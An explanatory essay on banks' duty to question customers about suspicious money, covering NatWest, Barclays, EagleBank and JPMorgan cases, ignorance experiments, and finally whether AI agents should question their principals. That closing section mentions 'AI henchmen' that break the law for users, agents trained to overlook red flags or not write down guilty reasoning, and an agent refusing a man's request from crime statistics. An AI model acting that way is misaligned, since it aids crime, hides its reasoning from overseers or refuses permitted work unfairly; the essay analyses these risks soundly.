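NatWest Group's *NWB Plc fined for breaches of regulations* (2021) states that the FCA will take no action against individual employees unless new evidence appears. The agreed facts attribute the failure to the first line of defence, the part of the bank that deals with customers. Howard Kennedy's *NatWest's Leaky Defence and the Importance of the Agreed Statement of Facts* calls this attribution a little odd, because the failed investigations took place under the nominated officer, and internal audit also missed the problem. Blaming the first line is also hard on the cash-centre staff, who belonged to it and had been right.

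### The same money at Barclays

Fowler Oldfield sent £46.8 million on to a Barclays account held by Stunt & Co, a gold business owned by James Stunt. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes how Barclays handled the account.

Barclays opened Stunt & Co's account in January 2015, rated the company low risk and expected a turnover of £3 million. According to the application, the company would not trade outside the European Union. Eleven days after the account opened, the company told the bank that it planned to buy gold in West Africa and sell it in the Middle East, but Barclays did not change the rating.

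That spring, the bank's wealth managers considered taking Stunt on as a private client. They could not verify where his wealth came from and did not pursue the relationship. They didn't pass their concerns to the people responsible for his company's account, so the bank continued to rate Stunt & Co as low-risk.

Fowler Oldfield made 561 payments in just over a year from July 2015, 361 of them for exactly £100,000. In January 2016, after press reports about Stunt's wealth, Barclays started a review. The relationship director required Stunt & Co to supply Fowler Oldfield's audited accounts, details of its anti-money-laundering checks and proof that it had passed tax inspections. Stunt & Co sent unaudited accounts, a certificate of incorporation, two directors' driving licences and a tax form. The form classified Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer, as mainly a retailer of food, drink or tobacco,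 and nobody at Barclays asked why.

The bank also asked Stunt's accountant for evidence of his client's source of wealth. More than six months later, the accountant replied that Stunt was "very reticent" about his finances, and enclosed a short, general letter with no supporting documents. The letter did not qualify under Barclays' list of acceptable documents. The relationship director conceded that many questions remained but thought the information sufficient, and the financial crime advisers agreed.

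In August 2016, law enforcement told Barclays that Fowler Oldfield was suspected of laundering money and that Stunt & Co was one of the main recipients. The intelligence team that received this message found 20 Barclays customers who had dealt with Fowler Oldfield, but never finished analysing them because it lacked staff. In September, police raided both firms and arrested 12 people at Fowler Oldfield. A different team at Barclays then investigated Stunt & Co, but nobody told it about the August message.

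The due diligence review and the investigation supported each other. In January 2017 the relationship director signed off the review, noting that discussions with the financial crime team were continuing. The investigators finished in March and recommended no further action. Their report repeated the accountant's unverified account of Stunt's wealth and mentioned the police raids, but left out the arrests and the fact that the raids concerned money laundering.

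The low rating also meant that Barclays did not carry out regular reviews in 2018 or 2019, even though a court had frozen the accounts. It investigated properly only in March 2021, after learning that the FCA was prosecuting NatWest, and reported its findings to the FCA that June.

The FCA fined Barclays £39.3 million, reduced from £56.2 million because it settled, for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. The £42 million total that the FCA announced includes a smaller penalty in a separate case. The fine was a regulatory penalty, not a criminal conviction. Two directors of Fowler Oldfield were convicted of money laundering in March 2025 and sentenced to more than 11 and 10 years, WealthBriefing reports. Stunt was acquitted the same day, on the basis that he had neither known nor suspected that the money was criminal. His acquittal did not help Barclays, because the bank's duty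 to question the payments did not depend on his guilt.

### The chief executive's friend

Senior managers at EagleBank, a community bank near Washington, D.C., knew that a customer was committing fraud. The bank admitted the facts in a non-prosecution agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), signed on 30 June 2026. Prosecutors promised not to bring charges as long as the bank keeps to the agreement's terms. The customer, whom the agreement does not name, ran his father's trucking company. The father was a neighbour, friend and business partner of EagleBank's chief executive.

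The son was kiting checks. In the simplest version, a customer with no money writes a $100,000 check on an account at one bank and deposits it at a second. The second bank credits him before it discovers the check is worthless. He uses the credit to cover an earlier check or pay a bill, then writes another worthless check to keep the first from bouncing. The false balances last until one bank stops paying the checks, which may leave another with the loss.

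EagleBank's managers suspected the trucking company of kiting in November 2008, when the chief executive wrote that something "doesn't smell right". The bank closed the company's account for kiting in December 2009, but by 2011 the company was banking there again. That year a loan committee declined to approve a government-backed loan of about $5 million to it. The father and son asked the chief executive for help, and a committee of directors approved the loan. When an employee reported more kiting that December, the relationship manager replied that the loan would soon put the company back on track. He asked colleagues to warn the chief executive before doing anything, because the father was his "dear friend".

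In March 2014 an analyst recommended closing the account, subject to management's approval. The bank recorded no decision and the account stayed open. In October 2016 another internal report found that the company's deposits and withdrawals were $125.7 million out of line with its usual activity. The reviewer could not work out why, but judged the activity reasonable, partly because it resembled activity in previous months, which was also kiting.

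Another bank froze the customer's accounts in May 2017. EagleBank's staff quickly returned enough checks to avoid a loss, and the chief executive thanked them in capital letters. The other bank lost nearly $6.3 million. When it asked EagleBank to hold the remaining money, the chief credit officer was reluctant because EagleBank had large loans to the trucking company, and taking its cash might put it out of business.

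The BSA officer recommended closing two of the accounts that September, in a memo of about 21 pages listing hundreds of suspicious checks. Five weeks later, the officer withdrew the recommendation in a short memo, reasoning that the company could now receive money only by wire and that the wires came from its parent company. The restriction did little to stop the customer, who had been using wires in his scheme since about the end of 2015, sending money to another account he controlled and bringing it back through a chain of checks.

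EagleBank caught him again in June 2020. The chief credit officer complained about giving him "another opportunity to play us", but the bank kept his accounts open because he still owed it money. He pleaded guilty to bank fraud that November, and EagleBank closed his deposit accounts around April 2021. He later received 40 months in prison, according to Gibson Dunn.

EagleBank filed several suspicious activity reports during these years, but its policy did not specify who had to decide whether to keep a customer after that, by when, or on what grounds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *EagleBank Agrees to Pay More than $9.7 Million* concludes that senior executives "repeatedly overrode" compliance staff who tried to close the accounts. EagleBank paid a fine of about $9.1 million and gave up $736,515 in overdraft fees. It admitted willfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering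 program from 2010 to 2021.

Like some of TD's employees, the EagleBank executives went beyond willful blindness, because they called the scheme kiting in their own emails. Yet EagleBank has no conviction, while NatWest has three convictions even though nobody proved guilty knowledge there. The prosecutors took into account EagleBank's cooperation, its improved controls and the retirement of several managers since the scheme. Their agreement with the bank does not protect any individual from prosecution.

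### JPMorgan and Jeffrey Epstein

JPMorgan settled the lawsuits over its dealings with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who sexually abused girls and young women, so no court decided what the bank knew about him. Epstein was a client from 1998 to 2013, and in 2008 he pleaded guilty in Florida to procuring a minor for prostitution. One of his victims and the US Virgin Islands, where he had a home, sued the bank in 2022. According to their court filings, employees raised concerns over several years about his large cash withdrawals and his conviction. In 2011 the bank's general counsel wrote that Epstein should not be a client, but the bank kept him for about two more years. The plaintiffs alleged that Jes Staley, a senior executive and friend of Epstein, had protected Epstein's relationship with the bank. Staley denied knowing about Epstein's crimes, and JPMorgan denied liability.

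In 2023 Judge Jed Rakoff allowed the main claims against JPMorgan to go ahead. The federal trafficking statute lets victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they "knew or should have known" was engaged in trafficking. That is easier to prove than the actual knowledge investors had to show in the case against Associated Bank. Rakoff was deciding whether to dismiss the claims, so he assumed the allegations were true and did not find that JPMorgan knew of the trafficking. The bank then agreed to pay $290 million to Epstein's victims and $75 million to the Virgin Islands, without admitting liability. Deutsche Bank, which took Epstein on after JPMorgan, settled a similar lawsuit for $75 million.

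### How a warning loses its force

A sponsor can protect a customer by being senior enough to make junior staff hesitate, as EagleBank's chief executive was. NatWest's relationship manager had no such power over the investigators, but he was their main source of information about the customer, so they accepted his opinion in place of evidence. NatWest's policies did not include the warning in the FCA's guidance against relying too heavily on relationship managers. The bank has since trained investigators to challenge these managers and reach their own decisions.

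A sponsor's explanation is most useful when it implies something the bank can check. If Fowler Oldfield's cash came from jewellers buying gold, as its relationship manager understood, most of it should have been notes that had recently passed through shops. Musty notes, many of them from Scotland, did not fit that explanation. The cash-centre staff could see this without knowing anything about the gold trade, but the investigators who had the explanation never handled the notes.

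Investigators also underestimate the risk when they judge each warning separately. Suppose that one gold dealer in 1,000 launders money, and that a warning is three times as likely to arise at a launderer as at an honest dealer. After one warning, the chance that the dealer is a launderer is only about 0.3%, so closing the alert may be reasonable. Six independent warnings would multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, and raise the chance to about 42%, but an investigator who starts again from one in 1,000 each time would still put it at 0.3%.

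Warnings are rarely independent of one another. The National Crime Agency asked about Fowler Oldfield because of the Scottish notes, so its request partly repeated what the cash centre had already noticed. But the smell and the bin liners were additional evidence, and the bank's investigators did not consider the significance of earlier cases when they opened new ones. NatWest now requires staff to escalate an account after repeated decisions not to report it.

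Finally, a bank can respond to a warning with a measure that only appears to resolve it. EagleBank restricted the trucking company to wires, and Barclays' relationship director signed a form promising further discussions. Each step gave the next person who worried about the account a reason to think someone had dealt with the problem. A restriction resolves a warning only if it would stop the conduct that caused it, and EagleBank's memo did not explain how limiting deposits to wires would stop a man who was using wires for kiting.

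## What experiments and outcomes show about asking

Published cases can't show how often banks fail to ask, because a bank that asks the right question early rarely makes the news. In an experiment, researchers can count both the people who ask and those who don't.

### A dollar and a button

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the best-known experiment on chosen ignorance in 2007. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) describes the design. One participant, the decider, chooses between two options that determine how much money she and an anonymous stranger receive. In the basic version, she knows all the amounts. Option A pays her $6 and the stranger $1, while option B pays them $5 each. About 74% of deciders gave up the extra dollar and chose B.

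In the hidden-information version, the decider knows that she is in one of two situations, each equally likely, but not which one.

| | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Decider $6, stranger $1 | Decider $6, stranger $5 |
| Option B | Decider $5, stranger $5 | Decider $5, stranger $1 |

Option A always pays the decider a dollar more than option B, and she can click a button for free to see how it would affect the stranger. Yet 44% of deciders did not click, and 86% of those took option A. Among the deciders who clicked and learned that option A would leave the stranger worse off, only 25% took it.

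*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) reports that when the interests conflicted, 37% of deciders in the hidden-information version made the generous choice, half the share who did so in the basic version.

Some of the people who didn't click would have taken the dollar anyway, as 26% did when they knew the amounts. If the two groups of deciders were similar, at least 18% of those in the hidden-information version didn't click but would have been generous if the screen had shown the amounts. They resemble David Luban's ostriches, who would have behaved well if they had known the truth. This estimate is rough because only 32 deciders took part in the hidden-information version.

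Larson and Capra suspected that some people had not bothered to click. They repeated the experiment with 54 students and replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that did not. Looking and not looking now took the same effort, and the researchers could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% of the deciders opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and everyone who did so then took the extra dollar.

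*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of the experiment. Forty percent of participants avoided information they could easily get about how their choices would affect others. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received the information automatically.

Rates of avoidance vary widely around the 40% average. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, looked at 14 of the studies and found rates from 16% to 73%. Some of the variation has an obvious cause, such as the price of the information, but some remains unexplained. We therefore can't apply the 40% average to bank tellers.

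### Why people don't look

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested with 4,626 participants whether people avoid information only to excuse selfish choices. They sent the decider's own payment to a third person and kept everything else in the experiment the same. The decider could no longer gain from option A, so she had no selfish choice to excuse, but many participants still didn't look. This is a reason not to conclude that 40% of people are willfully blind when it suits them.

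Comparing the two versions shows that at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance came from people protecting their image, including their opinion of themselves. If 44 people out of 100 don't click, that is at most about 8 to 15 of them. The rest may have been lazy, inattentive or confused, or may have wanted to avoid weighing one person's interests against another's.

Lazy or inattentive people are more like the negligent teller who never opened the account history than the teller who interrupted her colleague. Even the people looking for an excuse would probably not meet the American test for willful blindness, since a 50% chance of harming the stranger is hardly the high probability the test requires. A duty to inquire covers all of them, because it doesn't depend on why someone failed to ask.

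The experiments also suggest how to get people to look. Grossman and Hua describe a study in which ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively between looking and not looking, and fell further when they saw the information unless they declined it. Time pressure increased ignorance. Describing the situation as one of corruption made no difference, which suggests that training alone may not solve the problem.

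TD's cash reports, which filled in automatically, show how much a default can matter in a bank. If the form had stayed open until the employee entered the name of the person who brought the money, the employee would have had to make an active choice. That might have helped an employee who was just busy, but it wouldn't have stopped one who was taking gift cards from Sze.

The comparison with banks has limits. The participants had no duty to look, and nobody could punish them for not looking. A teller has a duty to ask and could lose her job if she doesn't, which should make her more likely to ask. But she also has to question the customer in person, and he may be offended. The participants only had to click a button, which is much easier, and nearly half of those in the original experiment didn't click it.

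### Asking for an anonymous company

Researchers can test whether mandatory questions work by posing as customers and seeing who asks. Findley, Nielson and Sharman did this in *Global Shell Games* with corporate service providers, firms that set up companies for other people. International standards require a company's real owner to be traceable, so these firms are supposed to identify their customers. The team wrote to them under 21 invented identities, as Sharman recounts in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Guest Post* (2014).

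For *Global Shell Games*, researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for a company that nobody could trace to its owner. They varied the emails at random. Some came from an apparently harmless consultant in a country with little corruption, and others from someone whose nationality and line of work suggested bribery or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules or offered to pay extra for secrecy.

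Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents at all. A criminal needs only one such firm. If each reply has a 22% chance of coming from a firm that asks for nothing, the chance of finding at least one among ten replies is

1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 92%

Some of the firms that emailed an offer might have asked for a passport before forming the company. But a criminal who was asked an awkward question could try another firm that had replied.

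Raising the apparent risk did not make firms more careful in the way the rules intend. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that signs of corruption reduced both the number of replies and compliance. Some of the fall in compliance may be less alarming than it looks, because a careful firm that would have asked an ordinary customer for documents might have ignored a suspicious one, which is a fairly effective way to refuse. Firms also complied less when the customer offered to pay a premium, which is harder to excuse because offering to pay extra for secrecy is a red flag.

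Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, found that reminding firms of international law had no significant effect overall, although firms in tax havens did respond. They also found that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied less than firms in developing countries or tax havens. One plausible reason is that rich countries had spent years pressing tax havens to license and inspect these firms, while the United States did neither for most of its own. If so, the experiment is evidence that rules work when somebody enforces them. But the researchers could not randomly assign rules to countries, so other differences between the countries may explain the result.

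*Banking Bad?* describes a similar test that Findley, Nielson and Sharman later ran on banks. They set up real companies with different risk profiles and emailed thousands of banks around the world about opening accounts. A company's apparent risk made little difference to how the banks responded.

This is a serious problem for enhanced due diligence, which depends on banks recognising which customers need more questions. A bank that asks everyone for the same three documents has met part of its duty, but it would give a high-risk customer, such as a dictator's son-in-law, no more scrutiny than a low-risk one. The experiment tested mainly the banks' first response, and they may have planned to look harder before opening an account. NatWest's handling of Fowler Oldfield suggests that later checks don't always make up for weak initial ones.

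### What the questions cost

Banks have a strong incentive to report customers they don't really suspect. The economist Előd Takáts analysed this incentive in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a launderer, but pays almost nothing for reporting an honest customer. If writing a report cost $500 and the fine for missing a launderer were $1 million, the bank would save money on average by reporting anyone with more than a 0.05% (1 in 2,000) chance of being a launderer. If the fine rose to $10 million, the threshold would fall to 1 in 20,000. As the threshold falls, a larger share of the reported customers are innocent, and investigators find it harder to pick out the guilty, until a bank that reports everyone gives the police no help in deciding whom to investigate.

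The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of SARs led to one.

The other 96% may still have been useful, because investigators can search the SAR database without contacting the bank, and a report that looks trivial may later connect two suspects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law-enforcement agencies in 2020 and found that more than 70% had used banks' BSA reports in their investigations. But that figure doesn't show how many reports they needed, since they could have relied heavily on a few thousand good ones.

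In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce some of this work. Besides issuing guidance on structuring and on decisions not to report, they told banks that filing a SAR does not oblige them to review the account separately afterwards to see whether the activity has continued. Many banks had been doing such reviews on a fixed schedule, but they may now rely on their ordinary risk-based monitoring. This seems sensible as long as that monitoring works, but at TD it would have missed most of the transactions. Morrison Foerster describes reducing burdens and focusing enforcement on willful misconduct as the two continuing trends in American regulation in 2026.

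A second problem is that staff may come to treat completing the form as the task. An examiner can easily check whether a file contains a tax return, but has to read the return to notice that it describes a gold dealer as a food retailer. Staff who know this will make sure the return is in the file. NatWest's investigators met their 30-day target partly by accepting explanations they hadn't tested. Requiring more questions would not have helped much, because the investigators would have had even less time to think about each answer.

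Honest customers bear some of the burden too. Most of those 16 million alerts must have concerned people who had done nothing wrong. Many never noticed, because an analyst cleared the alert using the bank's own records. Others had to find old statements or wait for a payment, and the bank doesn't pay for the delay.

Finally, a bank may close an account rather than question the customer. The Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated in 2018 that about 80% had closed accounts over the previous three years for reasons related to money-laundering risk. Some of those customers were presumably criminals, but a grocer who handles a lot of cash can also lose his account because checking him costs more than the bank earns from him. Closing an account protects the bank but may not reduce laundering, since the customer may move to a less careful bank or keep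 his money in cash.

President Trump signed an order against "politicized or unlawful debanking" in August 2025. It required regulators to stop using reputation risk as a reason to discourage banks from serving a customer, which led to the changes in the FFIEC's manual the following February. It also required them to look for banks that had refused customers because of their political or religious beliefs or lawful business. The order called for decisions based on individual, objective assessments of risk.

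The order could encourage banks to question a gun dealer about his accounts instead of turning away all gun dealers. It could also make them slower to drop a customer they have good reason to suspect. SARs are secret, so a bank that closes an account after filing one can't reveal the report to defend itself. A political activist who loses his account this way may sincerely believe that his politics were the reason.

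### How much crime the questions prevent

Critics of anti-money-laundering rules often point out how little criminal money the authorities recover. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze about 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system. The researcher Ronald Pol calculated in 2020 that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times as much as the authorities recover.

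These figures count only recovered money, so they leave out any laundering that the rules deter. If the rules deterred criminals from laundering just 2% of their money, that would be ten times the amount the UN estimates the authorities seize. The total amount of criminal money is also a guess, because launderers hide it.

The objection is right about the measure, but it doesn't establish that the deterrent effect is large. Sze's case provides a little evidence on both sides. He found other banks stricter than TD, so their questions probably got in his way. But he got past TD's staff cheaply. The gift cards he gave them cost about one cent for every $100 he moved through the bank, though he had other expenses.

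Questions at one bank may therefore just send a launderer to another. They reduce laundering overall only if banks that don't ask are hard enough to find, or expensive enough to use, that some criminals give up. The shell-company experiment suggests that finding a careless firm was fairly easy. On this evidence, mandatory questions probably make laundering less convenient, but nobody has shown by how much, and the effect can't be determined from the recovery figures.

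### The FATF's grades for the United States

The FATF evaluates whole countries. Its assessors visited the United States in March 2026, and it published their evaluation on 1 December (FATF, 2026). They assessed whether American law meets the FATF's 40 recommendations and graded how well the system works in practice against 11 outcomes.

*FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), a commentary that quotes the evaluation at length, reports that the United States did well on nine of the 11 outcomes. The assessors called the system "mature and highly capable" and praised its financial intelligence, its supervision of the main financial firms and its recovery of criminal assets. They gave the lowest grade to the other two outcomes, the transparency of company ownership and the supervision of businesses outside finance. Supervision received that grade because lawyers, accountants, estate agents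 and firms that set up companies still have no comprehensive duty to guard against money laundering.

The Treasury had announced in November that the FATF recognised the effectiveness of the American system, while a trade journal headlined its report *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (2026). Both descriptions are defensible, because the United States got good grades where it makes firms ask questions and supervises them, and poor grades where it mostly doesn't. This pattern fits what Allred and colleagues found about company-formation firms in rich countries.

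Assessors grade laws, institutions and examples of their work, not how much laundering takes place. TD left most of its transactions unmonitored until 2024 in a country whose bank supervision the FATF counts as a strength. Even the good grade for recovering assets may mean recovering only a small fraction of criminal money, if other countries do no better.

The United States received the same low grade on ownership ten years earlier, when FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) found that serious gaps in the law prevented timely access to accurate information. Congress responded by creating the ownership database, and companies began reporting in January 2024. By the time the assessors arrived, FinCEN had exempted domestic companies under an interim rule. The assessors estimated that the reduced scheme would cover 11,667 foreign companies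 a year, compared with the 32 million companies originally intended. They found that the United States had not shown that such a narrow scheme was proportionate to the risks.

They accepted that American investigators can identify a company's owners in a complex case. But a bank opening an account can't spend months on one company, as an investigator can.

FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before it exempted them, and it plans to delete the information about Americans. It cites privacy and data security, which are reasonable concerns for a database that size. The FATF has given the United States three years to act on its main recommendations. One of them is to end the exemption for American owners, which FinCEN made permanent in August.

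## Whether AI agents should have to question their principals

An AI agent is a system that can carry out tasks by itself, such as booking a flight or paying a bill, for a principal, usually its user or the business that deploys it. AI agents, like American lawyers and real estate agents, have no comprehensive duty to ask where money comes from.

Suppose a user gives an agent access to her bank account and, without giving a reason, tells it to send $40,000 to five new accounts in payments of $8,000. She might be paying roofers or sharing an inheritance with her cousins. She might also be layering drug money, or obeying a fraudster who has told her, as one told Mrs Philipp, to move her savings somewhere safe. The agent could make the payments immediately or first ask what they are for.

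### Four possible rules

Lawmakers or developers could choose among at least four rules, each of which resembles part of the law on banks.

| Rule | What the agent does | Closest part of bank law |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty rule: help unless certain of wrongdoing | It makes the payments unless it knows they are criminal, for example because the user has said so. | Laws that require actual knowledge, as in the receiver's case against Associated Bank |
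| No-avoidance rule: never avoid confirming a suspicion | If it thinks a crime is highly probable, it may not steer clear of evidence that would settle the matter. | Willful blindness |
| Red-flag rule: ask when red flags appear | It asks what the payments are for, because five equal sums to five new accounts call for an explanation. | The suspicious-transaction rule, and enhanced due diligence (EDD) for unusual transactions |
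| Ask-everyone rule: ask before every high-risk task | It asks anyone who wants to send this much to a new account, even in a single payment with an invoice attached. | Customer due diligence (CDD), and EDD for whole categories of customer |

The no-avoidance rule would not require the agent to ask about the request as it stands, because five unexplained payments do not make a crime highly probable. The amounts are also weaker evidence than they were at the shoe repairer's bank. Banks file the $10,000 report only for cash, so nobody needs to split an electronic transfer to avoid it.

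But suppose the agent searches the user's email for the account numbers and finds a message saying "keep them small so nobody asks where it came from". The agent might now have reason to think that a crime is highly probable. If the next message in the thread would settle the question, the no-avoidance rule would bar the agent from skipping it to finish the job.

### Agents that follow the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the most developed proposal for binding agents to the law. They want developers to build agents that serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They call the alternative an AI henchman, which breaks the law whenever this serves its principal and it expects to get away with it. They think the case for a legal requirement is strongest in government, where people often have trouble suing officials who break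 the law. They are unsure when the requirement should cover private agents like the one making the five payments.

AI agents cannot currently break the law, because the law imposes duties only on persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling AIs to follow the law to telling cows to follow it. O'Keefe and his co-authors would therefore make agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. They answer the objection that an agent is just a tool by imagining a knife that could perceive a coming murder and retract its blade. They think it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether existing law offers precedents for entities that have duties without being full legal persons.

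Many laws also require a state of mind, and it is controversial whether an AI has one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways around this:

- A court could infer knowledge from outward facts. For example, the law might say that an agent knows any information in its input.
- It could read the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The authors warn that this text may not reflect how the model really reached its decision, so the absence of guilty reasoning proves little.
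- It could use interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model.
- Lawmakers could drop the mental element for agents and forbid only the conduct, such as making false statements to obtain someone's property.

Scholars have not settled whether or how to attribute mental states to AI systems. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), most participants preferred to attribute them based on what best explains a system's behaviour, rather than by looking for subjective experience, though many remained sceptical of attributing them at all.

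If the law treats an agent as knowing everything in its input, the agent can't plead that it overlooked an email about keeping payments small, even though a human assistant might honestly have missed it. But a business could avoid this rule by keeping incriminating emails out of the input, much as a bank could have one employee handle a customer's cash and another handle the customer's file. If an agent wrote in its chain of thought that the payments were probably laundering and that it had better not open the next message, prosecutors would have clearer evidence of willful blindness than they usually get from a human. Developers might then be tempted to train models not to write down such reasoning.

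The proposal gives less guidance on how hard an agent must look for a crime. It discusses what an agent should do when the law is unclear, such as predicting how a court would rule. In the case of the five payments, the law is clear enough, but the agent is unsure where the money came from. O'Keefe and colleagues say that how often an agent should check in with its principal is an important design question, but they concentrate on making agents follow the law in general.

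Under agency law, an agent must obey only lawful instructions and cannot excuse a crime by saying that the principal ordered it. An agent that knew the $40,000 was drug money would therefore have to refuse. But ordinary criminal law does not require a private assistant to ask where an employer's money came from. An AI agent with the same duties as that assistant would be subject only to something like the certainty and no-avoidance rules. It would have to ask about red flags only if it worked for a bank or another business that already has a duty to inquire.

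### Who is liable when an agent helps

A user is liable for her own crime whether or not she used an agent. It is harder to say whether anyone else is liable for the agent's help. A court cannot convict the model as an accomplice. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) nevertheless calls such help "complicit facilitation", and it draws its test cases from real court judgments.

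*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers the reverse case, in which an agent hires a human to buy a van or obtain a weapon. To be guilty under English law, a helper must at least know the "essential matters" of the offence, but the principal need not be guilty. The human could therefore be convicted even though nobody can prosecute the agent. A helper who suspects nothing is safe from conviction, like the stranger in Posner's example who unknowingly carries a box of cocaine across the street.

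Companies that provide AI are unlikely to be accomplices just because criminals use their products. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that aiding and abetting generally requires an intention to help the crime succeed. It contrasts the prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx. Employees of Backpage, a website full of prostitution ads, edited the ads to disguise what they were selling and coached customers on wording. Several of its executives were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial.

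A developer whose general-purpose agent never asks about payments looks more like FedEx than Backpage, unless the developer advertises the agent as asking no questions or trains it to help users disguise their transfers.

This may leave a gap when a company replaces an employee with an agent. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that corporate criminal liability in America and England depends on a human with a guilty mind. If an agent replaces the shoe repairer's teller and reads a message revealing that the cash is a drug dealer's, a court may have no employee whose knowledge it can attribute to the bank. Even combining the employees' knowledge would not help if none of them has read the message.

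Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would fill the gap by attributing an agent's conduct to the humans and companies behind it. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. Courts already attribute intent to corporations, and people can be bound by contracts that their software made without human review. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal fiction called "operational agency" for similar problems. A simpler suggestion, published on Oxford Law Blogs (2024), is to hold the people and organisations that deploy AI to a standard of reasonable care.

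A duty to inquire would fit that last suggestion well. As in the NatWest case, nobody would have to prove a state of mind. A regulator could test whether a business's agent asks about suspicious payments, and would not need to decide whether machines can have beliefs.

### The case for a duty

A widely used AI model that never asks questions is available to every criminal, whereas a teller with the same habit is useful only to those who can get to her window. A launderer who finds wording that gets the model to comply can also share it. The shell-company experiment suggested that criminals need only a few careless firms, and a single careless model could serve any number of customers.

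Opponents reply that scale also multiplies mistakes, because a model that questions users too readily will bother every honest user who splits a payment. Participants in the law-following AI workshop raised a related worry about automatic compliance. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and legislators may have written some rules assuming that nobody would enforce them fully. Supporters can answer that a question is much milder than a speeding fine, since the user who explains about her roofers still gets her payments made.

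Asking is also easy for an agent, which has no queue of customers, no bonus that depends on keeping a rich client and no friendship with a customer. But a question may still delay the user's work. If the agent works overnight, the roofers will have to wait until she wakes up. The agent could reduce the delay by asking when she assigns the task, though it may discover the red flag only later, as with the message in her email.

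A more worrying possibility is that an agent could be built not to notice warning signs. A bank can train its tellers badly, but it cannot remove their ability to see that a shop is empty. A developer may be able to train a model to treat five equal payments as unremarkable, and a business that deploys the model can instruct it never to ask what a payment is for. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, by default, there may be a market for AI henchmen. An agent that never becomes suspicious would be even more convenient, because it could comply perfectly with the no-avoidance rule.

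Opponents could accept all this and propose a narrower ban, covering only designs and instructions meant to keep agents ignorant. Honest developers would then be free to decide when a question is useful. But it is hard to prove what a design was meant to do. TD's managers left emails about their budget, whereas a model might overlook red flags because its developer rewarded it for finishing tasks quickly, without anyone intending to help launderers. It is easier to test whether an agent asks questions than to establish why it doesn't, which is a good reason to prefer the red-flag rule to a ban that depends on intent.

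### The case against a duty

A user may want to keep the reasons for her payments private even when they are legal. She could be paying a divorce lawyer, a clinic and three months' rent on a flat her husband doesn't know about. The developer may store her answer, and a court may later order the developer to hand it over. Supporters of a duty to ask can reply that an agent with access to her bank account and email already knows a lot about her, and that it could ask a narrow question and not keep the answer. But banks keep records partly so that supervisors can check that they asked. An agent that kept no records would protect her privacy but make the duty hard to enforce.

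Most people an agent questioned would probably be honest, and some might be questioned more than others. The workshop proceedings describe an agent that learns from crime statistics that men are more often violent and then refuses a man's request that it would grant to a woman. An agent asking about money could similarly come to treat foreign names as red flags. The ask-everyone rule reduces this danger by giving the agent less choice about whom to question, but it bothers more people than the red-flag rule does. Under the red-flag rule, someone has to test whether the agent's suspicions are fair.

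It is also easy to lie to an agent. If it asks what the five payments are for, a launderer can type "roofers". A bank can demand statements from another bank, whereas an agent may have only the user's word and whatever documents she uploads, which she could have forged with another AI. Supporters might say that a lie is still useful because it may contradict something in her email and gives investigators evidence that she knew she had something to hide. A fraud victim who has to explain the payments may realise that the story makes no sense, although phone calls from Barclays did not stop Mrs Philipp.

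This objection seems to me partly right about launderers, but weaker where the agent can check the answer. If the agent can see the email, invoices for five roofs would reasonably support the answer, but five names that appear nowhere else would not. In *Musselman*, the court gave no credit for inquiries that obviously would not produce a real answer. A duty that any reply could satisfy would have the same defect, but one that required evidence would make the privacy problem worse.

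Banks question customers because the law requires it, and AI developers have no such legal duty. No government agency is set up to receive reports from developers either, so an agent that finds an answer unsatisfactory can only refuse, ask again or leave the matter to the bank. The bank will check the payments anyway and can compare them with years of account history.

Supporters can reasonably reply that the agent may have read the message that explains the payments, while the bank sees only five transfers. The lack of a mandate is harder to answer. It gives developers a reason to be cautious about inventing their own, though it does not show that legislators should refuse to create one. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves prefer law to developers' moral views partly because elected legislatures make the law.

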